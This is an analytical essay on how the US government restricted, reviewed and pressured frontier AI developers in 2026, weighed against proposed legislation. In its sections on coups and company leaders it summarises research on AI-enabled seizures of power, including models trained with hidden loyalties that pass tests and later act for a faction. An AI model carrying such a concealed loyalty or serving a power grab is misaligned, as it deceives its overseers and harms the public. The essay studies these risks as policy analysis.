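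David Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driver's licenses and are known for long waits. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicts that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the US would be at a disadvantage against China, which would not accept the same limits. Long queues are a real danger if an agency has few staff and no deadline. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected Anthropic's rivals and critics to accuse it of trying to lock in its own dominance. The framework would exempt small developers, since it covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. But a challenger would have to pass those thresholds, and so come under the rules, to catch up with Anthropic.

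The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override to apply to any restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used". Officials could not avoid these safeguards by using an export letter instead of an emergency order. The override would be hard to use because, under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress could avoid this problem by making each restriction expire after, say, 60 days unless Congress votes to continue it.

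### Rules for the government's own AI

The two House bills would not limit what officials do with a model they already have. Amodei suggested several such limits, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and an end to government purchases of Americans' data for bulk analysis. Two broader ideas would add checks, one inside the model and one in Congress.

#### Law-following AI

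Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars have argued that AI agents in government should be "law-following", meaning that they refuse to break the law even if a user orders them to. Officials have always needed many people to carry out an unlawful order, and some refuse, resign or tell the press. Amodei worries that a fully automated drone army would obey such an order. He wants autonomous weapons to be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A judge or legal panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to check for legitimate authority.

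This would work best for flagrant violations, such as an order to fire on peaceful protesters. A law-following model refuses only what the law forbids, so it would have done little in the example of the foreign consulate and the purchased location data, where the main limits were an executive order and a department manual. The model may also have no way to check a claim that a judge has signed a warrant, and anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing.

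People could die if a model mistakenly refuses an order in combat. American soldiers must presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, which reduces mistaken refusals. Developers could train a model to do the same.

The Pentagon has asked only for lawful uses, so it would have trouble objecting in principle to a model that refuses unlawful orders. It could still object to a vendor deciding what is lawful. The D.C. Circuit has already treated Claude's built-in restrictions as evidence of a supply chain risk, so a developer that trained such a model could lose its contract unless Congress required the refusals.

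#### Legislative approval of major deployments

Congress could also require agencies to get its approval before they put AI to a major new use. For example, the Pentagon might need a vote in Congress before it lets a model direct weapons without a human operator or search records on millions of Americans. The agency would describe the use and the safeguards and name the official responsible, with secret details in a classified annex.

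How much a bill would limit the president depends largely on what happens if Congress does nothing. The law on arms exports requires the president to notify Congress of large weapons sales, and Congress can pass a resolution to stop one. But the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never blocked a sale this way. A deadlock in Congress therefore lets a sale go ahead, whereas it would block a deployment that needed Congress's approval first.

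Votes are slow, and Hegseth wants soldiers to have new models within 30 days of release. Congress could reduce the delay by approving uses instead of individual models, so the Pentagon could replace an old model with a better one without another vote. A majority loyal to the president might approve whatever he asked for, but its members would at least have to vote for it.

### Would a statute enlarge the power?

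Some critics think that asking for a law invites the control that the law is supposed to prevent. Just Security quotes Adam Thierer, who complained that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington" by inviting far-reaching controls, although he also condemned the June letter.

The legal argument behind this worry is strong. Under Justice Jackson's categories in the steel mill case, a president is most powerful when Congress has authorized his action. Lutnick's letter had a weak legal basis, and export law let him restrict only foreign access. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let a future secretary stop an American company from selling a model to Americans, or even developing it. IEEPA is a discouraging precedent, because Congress passed it in 1977 to rein in presidents' emergency economic powers, and dozens of emergencies under it are still in effect.

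The main reply is that officials already use the power, and that the weakness of its legal basis did not protect Anthropic or OpenAI in time. A statute would at least require officials to give reasons and meet deadlines. Jackson himself preferred emergency powers that Congress had written into law in advance.

But this reply works only if the new law also stops officials from using older powers to restrict models. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this by making itself the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the executive branch, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause and would add a power while leaving export letters and the Defense Production Act as they are, so the objection applies much more strongly to it.

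The exclusivity clause has a weakness too, because it depends on the official's reason for acting. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, and a later secretary could cite the risk of foreign espionage instead of a catastrophe. Presidents have also ignored such clauses. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was supposed to be the exclusive means for certain wiretaps, but President George W. Bush authorized wiretaps outside it after the September 11, 2001, attacks. His lawyers relied partly on Congress's broadly worded authorization to use military force. The FRONTIER Act would counter that argument, because it says no other law authorizes a restriction of this kind unless that law expressly mentions the act's emergency section.

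Neither bill sets an expiry date for its emergency power. An expiry date would require Congress to vote again on whether to keep the power after seeing how a secretary had used it, as Congress regularly does with the Defense Production Act.

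## How unclear authority can put control in a few hands

Congress has not passed any of these bills, so the officials who acted on frontier models in 2026 used older powers or none. The table compares their main actions with President Biden's 2023 reporting order and with the laws of the EU, Britain and China.

| Case | Who acted | Legal basis | Standard | Publicity | Court review | Duration | Limits on the government's own use |
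|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting order, 2023 | Biden, through the Commerce Department | DPA, Title VII | More than 10^26 computing operations | Public order | Available, but no ruling | No end date; Trump revoked it | Reports only, no use of models |
| "Any lawful use" term, January 9 | Hegseth | General purchasing authority | "Lawful", undefined | Public memorandum; contracts partly public | Little, because sellers agree | No end date | Existing law and department policy |
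| DPA threat, February 24 | Hegseth | DPA, Title I, if it applied | The president's view of defense needs | Private meeting, soon public | None, because no order followed | Three-day deadline | None |
| Government-wide ban and § 3252 designation | Trump and Hegseth | None cited for the ban; 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | An "adversary" may subvert a system | Social media posts; reasons disclosed during the lawsuit | Paused after four weeks, struck down after six months | Permanent | None in the statute |
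| § 4713 exclusion | Hegseth | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | "Any person" may manipulate a product | Notice to Anthropic afterward | D.C. Circuit only; upheld | No end date | None in the statute |
| Export letter, June 12 | Lutnick | Export Control Reform Act and a regulation | Not stated | Private letter, which Anthropic disclosed | A customer sued, then dropped the case | 18 days, with no end date set | None |
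| Review of new models | Trump; the NSA's director sets the threshold | Executive Order 14409 | Classified benchmarks | Public order, private framework | The order creates no right to sue | Up to 30 days | "Appropriate" terms, unpublished |
| GPT-5.6 delay | Two White House offices | None | Not stated | News reports, then OpenAI | None, because OpenAI agreed | 13 days | None published |
| Reported pause in cryptography research | NSA, which disputes the reports | None known | Not stated | News reports | None | Unknown | None known |
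| EU AI Act | European Commission | Articles 91 to 93 | Compliance and systemic risk | Public rules | EU courts, usually afterward | Interim bans have no set end | Strictly necessary data, deleted after use |
| British notice to Apple | A minister, with a judicial commissioner | Investigatory Powers Act, section 253 | Necessary and proportionate | Secret until the press reported it | A tribunal, partly in private | Two years, renewable | A separate warrant or authorization |
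| Chinese National Intelligence Law | Intelligence services | Articles 7 and 14 | "Necessary" help, undefined | Secret | No specific route | No limit | None in those articles |

The last column is nearly empty for the American cases of 2026. The statutes behind them cover obtaining a product or keeping it from someone else, with few rules on what officials may do with it afterward. Congress had little reason to add such rules when the product was steel or a microchip. The omission is more serious for a frontier model, which can do some of an official's work.

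### One official can start the process

Lutnick did not need anyone else's agreement to send the June 12 letter. An official who can act alone doesn't have to persuade a colleague who knows more about hacking or worries more about allies, and a developer that wants the decision changed has to please only that official.

One person's decision can also become the whole government's within hours. The ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California includes State Department instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", citing President Trump's wishes. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced on X that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. The dispute concerned a Pentagon contract, but eight civilian agencies issued orders like these, which the government's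 lawyers later described as "internal IT housekeeping".

Section 3252 requires the defense secretary to consult others first, which is meant to involve more people in the decision. Two senior Pentagon officials signed a joint recommendation to designate Anthropic, but Hegseth had already announced the designation on X and said the decision was final, so they could hardly have recommended anything else.

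A president is supposed to direct the agencies, and the government would be hard to run if each office kept its own list of acceptable suppliers. The objection is to the order of events, because consultation is a check only if the official required to consult can still change his mind.

### Secrecy hides the standard

A developer can't follow a rule that the government keeps secret. Lutnick gave no reason in June, the benchmarks for reviewing new models are classified, and the White House has kept the framework private. Curi reports that officials have now reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Outsiders cannot tell whether they applied the same standard each time.

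That uncertainty lets officials change the standard from one model to the next. A developer treated worse than its rival has nothing to compare its case with. A cautious company may also do more than officials would have asked, because it doesn't know how little would satisfy them.

Companies may add to the secrecy by keeping quiet about disputes with the government. In his March memorandum, Emil Michael cited Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason the risk had grown, and the appeals court upheld the exclusion that followed. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. Much of what the public knows about the February ultimatum comes from Anthropic's public refusal and its lawsuit.

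### A threat works before any court rules

Hegseth gave Anthropic a three-day deadline in February, and Lutnick's export letter took effect within hours. Anthropic's fastest court victory came 17 days after it sued, when Judge Lin granted the preliminary injunction. Lutnick lifted the export controls after 18 days, so if Anthropic had sued the day the letter arrived and won just as quickly, the controls would have ended only about one day sooner.

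Unsettled law makes quick relief harder to get. A company that wants a court to suspend an order while the case continues must make a "strong showing" that it will probably win. The court also considers whether the company would suffer irreparable harm, whether a pause would harm the government, and what the public interest requires. The D.C. Circuit set out this test in its April 8 order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The judges wrote that Anthropic's petition raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk, and left the exclusion in force. A strong showing is difficult on a question that no court has answered, so a legal gap tends to help whoever has already acted, at the stage when the developer most needs relief.

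The delay did much less harm in California. Anthropic estimated that without the injunction, its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent. By the summer the government was arguing that the company had not been hurt, since its valuation had risen and no agency had yet terminated its contracts. Lin answered that her injunction was the reason. Seventeen days was soon enough to save contracts that ran for months or years, but it would have been too late for OpenAI, which put GPT-5.6 on general release 13 days after the limited preview began.

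### Officials can turn to another statute

The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that after Lin struck down the § 3252 designation, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defense industry. He was right, because Hegseth had also excluded the company under § 4713, and Lin had no power to review that exclusion. Hegseth could use § 4713 without waiting for the § 3252 designation to fail.

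Suppose officials have three laws to try against a developer, and the developer has a 70% chance of defeating them under each. Officials need only one law to hold, so the developer has to win all three cases. If the cases were independent, that would happen only about 34% of the time. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a finding of retaliation in one case makes the same argument easier in the next.

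This can happen without bad faith. Congress passes overlapping laws to cover different situations, and there is no public evidence that Lutnick's letter was connected to the Pentagon's dispute. Even if the two were unrelated, Anthropic was in a weaker position because it was already fighting two designations when the letter arrived. It negotiated over the letter instead of starting a third case.

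### Why control of AI differs from control of other goods

Governments have long decided who gets scarce or dangerous goods. But a president who controlled all the country's copper in 1951 still needed clerks to collect taxes and soldiers to carry out orders. Control of AI is different because a model may eventually do the work of the clerks, and perhaps that of the soldiers too.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* explains how soldiers and civil servants limit a president. They have their own views and a duty to obey the law. They also lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have strong reasons to resist an abuse of power. Unless the law requires otherwise, a government could have AI systems built simply to obey. The threat of prosecution or a lost career would not deter these systems as it can deter a person. A single AI system might also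 eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy, so it could do more damage than one corrupt employee.

The article's example is a system that combines purchased data, footage from public cameras and records such as mortgage applications. It identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends whom to prosecute. It would probably find thousands of real crimes that nobody had noticed, which might be valuable. An official could also aim it at his opponents and ignore his friends, and the opponents would have trouble defending themselves, because courts rarely accept a claim of selective prosecution. Without the system, the same campaign would require many human investigators, and any one of them might tell a reporter.

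Military work could change in the same way. According to the D.C. Circuit, Claude could be set up so that it "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target" and then launches a strike.

The people who oversee the executive branch need these tools too. In August 2025 Anthropic and GSA, which answers to the president, announced an agreement to supply Claude to Congress and the courts as well as to executive agencies. An agency that arranges access for all three branches could in principle interrupt it for Congress and the courts. Congressional investigators would then have worse tools than the automated agency they were examining.

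### The Forethought argument about coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyze this danger in the most depth in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research organization Forethought. They begin with the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and can lose power if enough of them refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hard-liners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI can do the work of those troops and officials, their refusal would no longer stop a coup.

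The paper describes several ways a small group could exploit this. A leader could have the government's AI systems built to be loyal to him personally. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it behaved normally in tests but later acted for whoever it was loyal to. Or a few people could get exclusive access to a model that is very good at what a coup requires, such as planning, hacking, designing weapons and persuading the public.

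Exclusive access to the best model adds an advantage for people plotting a coup, because they can do things with it that their opponents cannot do with the next best model. Opponents with an equally good model could use it to detect an intrusion or plan a defense. Fewer people would also see what the plotters were doing with the model. The paper warns that company leaders or government officials could demand such access on security grounds, and it would be hard to tell whether their concern was sincere.

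The government's 2026 demands would contribute to this concentration of control in different ways. Removing a usage policy or a trained-in refusal makes a model more useful for carrying out an improper order, and controlling access determines who else could use the same model to respond. US officials pursued both that year, though through different departments and for different stated reasons. The review of new models also gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer's partners get it.

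The argument depends on AI that can replace most of the people a ruler needs, and replacing soldiers and police would also take a great many machines. There is no evidence that any official in these cases wanted more than a useful product or a safer release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly notes that concentrated power does not by itself establish a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. The 2026 cases help explain why corrections might fail, since courts and Congress often responded after the event, but they are much weaker evidence of how influence becomes harmful.

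### If one political party received a model first

In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner gives an example far less dramatic than a coup, in which only the Republican National Committee becomes a "trusted partner" before an election.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in mid-September and, at the government's request, offers it only to partners until after Election Day. For about seven weeks, the Republicans could use it to test messages, find wavering voters in their files, write thousands of local ads and secure their own networks. If partners got a version with fewer safeguards, as they did with Mythos 5, someone could also use it to break into the Democrats' networks, which would be a crime.

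The Democrats would still have the best model on general sale, so the Republicans' advantage would be how much better their model was. The 13 days of the GPT-5.6 preview would probably not decide an election, but several months with a much better model might, at least if the election were close.

The Democrats would have a strong legal claim if they could prove what had happened. The First Amendment bars officials from favoring a party for its views. The Hatch Act forbids most federal employees, though not the president, to use their authority to influence an election. If the developer gave the Republicans the model for free, that could also violate the ban on corporate contributions to party committees. But the Democrats would first have to learn who was on the list. The White House would say, as it did in July, that companies choose their own partners, and the developer might say that it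 had only shared names with the government. The election would be over before a judge ordered either to produce emails.

The same facts could have an innocent explanation. Russian intelligence officers hacked the Democratic National Committee in 2016, and officials who saw a similar attack on the Republicans might quickly give them a model that was good at cyber defense. People outside the government could not tell this from favoritism unless the government published its standard for choosing partners. The Democrats could then use that standard to ask for the same protection.

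A scheme like this would also need the developer to stay silent. Companies normally want both parties as customers, and some employees would probably talk. These are considerable protections, but a developer that had just seen a rival lose its best product for 18 days might be reluctant to complain.

Conner also finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to what a model says as a condition of its release. Such changes would affect every user, not just a party's staff. There is no evidence that this has happened, but OpenAI's unexplained changes during the GPT-5.6 talks suggest that outsiders could not easily check whether it had.

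### Does an earlier stance on regulation predict conduct?

Biden issued an order that made developers report on their safety tests. Trump campaigned on repealing it, saying that it hindered innovation. But in February 2026, his defense secretary threatened Anthropic with the same law that Biden had used. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) calls this threat probably the most expansive act of government AI regulation in US history. Conner counts only two main categories of regulation in Biden's order, and considers both small beside the program that Trump's officials have assembled.

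Two administrations are a small sample, and Biden's never faced a model that could hack as well as Mythos. New capabilities probably best explain the events of June, when officials set up the review, restricted Fable 5 and compared GPT-5.6 to Mythos. Conner concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. But Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so it cannot explain Hegseth's memorandum in January or his threats in February.

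A personal feud would better explain what happened in February. The Pentagon accepted similar limits from OpenAI on the day it blacklisted Anthropic, and one of its representatives accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan, accepted that the government could stop buying from Anthropic but called the designation "the destruction of a company for its political and philosophical orientation", Lee and colleagues report. OpenAI's terms were weaker than Anthropic's in some respects, so the Pentagon may have had a less personal reason for treating the two companies differently. Hostility to Anthropic also cannot explain why the January memorandum covered every vendor, or why officials delayed a model from OpenAI.

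A more convincing explanation is that an official may dislike rules for a whole industry because they slow it down, yet want the freedom to give one company an order. Curi places Michael and David Sacks among the officials wary of new regulation, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight. Yet it was Michael who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic and promised export controls for labs that don't cooperate.

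If that is right, an administration's stance on regulation may still predict how it exercises control. Biden's reporting order and his rule on exporting model weights both set a public threshold for every developer, while Trump's officials more often dealt with one company at a time. But there were exceptions under both presidents. In 2022 Biden's Commerce Department sent Nvidia a private "is informed" letter about selling advanced chips to China, and in 2026 Trump's GSA asked for comments on its contract clause. So a government's views on regulation seem to predict poorly whether it will use compulsory powers over AI, and only moderately well how it will use them.

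### Company leaders also hold concentrated power

Every new model exists first inside the company that made it, where a few people decide who may use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted access to the company's next system. Without oversight, they could begin using it to gather power for themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

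Reducing officials' power would not automatically make anyone safer, because government testers who see a model before its release are outsiders who might notice a problem. In April, Anthropic alone decided which companies could try Mythos, and a company it left out had no right to an explanation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that neither concentrated nor wide access is safe in itself. Much depends on whether people can hold the decision makers accountable and contest their decisions.

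The government still has powers that no company has. It can send an executive to prison, and a developer cannot switch to another federal government the way a customer who dislikes Anthropic's terms can switch to OpenAI. A company's leaders and the government can check each other when they disagree, as Anthropic did when it publicly refused Hegseth's term. The worst arrangement would be a private agreement between an executive and a few officials, because neither side would have a reason to expose the other. Unpublished partner lists and frameworks make such an agreement easier to hide.

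### Voters and emergencies

Officials answer to voters in a way that company executives do not, which was the Pentagon's best argument for its contract term. That argument is weaker when decisions are secret. Voters did not elect Hegseth or Lutnick, although the Senate confirmed them. The Constitution also bars Trump from being elected again, so voters can respond to his choices only by voting for or against his party's candidates.

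In an emergency, the commerce secretary may need to act without waiting for a committee, for example if a model were helping criminals shut down hospitals. Urgency can justify delaying an explanation, but officials should still give one. Section 4713, for example, lets an agency head postpone notice in an emergency but not skip it. Lutnick did not promise a later explanation in his letter, though 18 days would have been enough time to write a page of reasons.

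### Which checks worked

Judge Lin's rulings protected Anthropic from the government-wide ban and from Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with it at all. The agencies complied with her preliminary injunction for more than five months. When the government asked for a seven-day delay before the permanent injunction took effect, she refused because it had not shown that complying with the preliminary one had done any harm.

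In the D.C. Circuit, 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google joined briefs for Anthropic, but their support did not change the result. Outside pressure may have had more effect in June, when security experts and members of both parties questioned the export controls. But Lutnick lifted the controls only after Anthropic made new commitments, so the pressure may not have been decisive.

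Anthropic defeated the threat to use the Defense Production Act against it simply by refusing. Other developers were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, which made Anthropic easier to replace but also weakened any claim that the armed forces had to compel Anthropic to sell.

The civil servants whom LawAI describes as a check on the president did not resist in February, and most of the agencies' orders went out within hours. This is weak evidence against the theory, because an order to stop using a chatbot is not plainly illegal and few people would resign over it.

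Congress sent letters and renewed the Defense Production Act without settling how the Act applies to AI. Public comment achieved more, since it led GSA to drop its lawful-purpose license without any company having to sue or risk its business.
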